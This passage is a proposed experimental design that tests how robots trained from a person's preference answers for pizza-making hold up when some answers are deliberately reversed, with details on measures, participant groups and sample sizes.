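A program would train four robots for each person from these answers, using an ordinary fit and a robust method. It would apply each method once to the answers as given and once to the same answers with a fifth of the choices reversed. If the person already slips on 14% of answers, the reversals would raise the error rate to about 28%. Reversing recorded answers lets the researchers control the number of errors without asking anyone to answer badly. A fifth robot would follow only the recipe, to show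 how much the answers contribute.

The same person would then make pizzas with all five robots in random order, without knowing which was which. The researchers would record the number of pizzas finished, the person's movements and waiting time, how often the person undid the robot's actions, and the person's ratings of mental demand and satisfaction. At the end, the person would choose a robot to keep. The main result would be how much each measure worsens when the program reverses some of the answers, and whether it worsens less with the robust method.

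Random reversals are the easiest errors to withstand, so a second group of participants should have the same number of reversals concentrated on one kind of clip, such as clips with a crowded counter. A third group could test ties, with each person working with one robot trained with the "equally good" answers and another trained without them.

Each group would need about 34 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a standard deviation between two robots used by the same people. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 90 people per group. Sessions in the PIE study typically lasted 45 minutes and covered four pizzas, including one for practice, so making two pizzas with each of five robots would probably take two visits.

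The first visit could also show how often people's answers really conflict with their actions. Whenever someone calls a robot's action unacceptable and then does the equivalent themselves, the researchers could replay the moment afterwards and ask why. The person might say that they pressed the wrong button, that the counter was full, or that they wanted to do that part themselves. Each explanation calls for a different change to the reward model.
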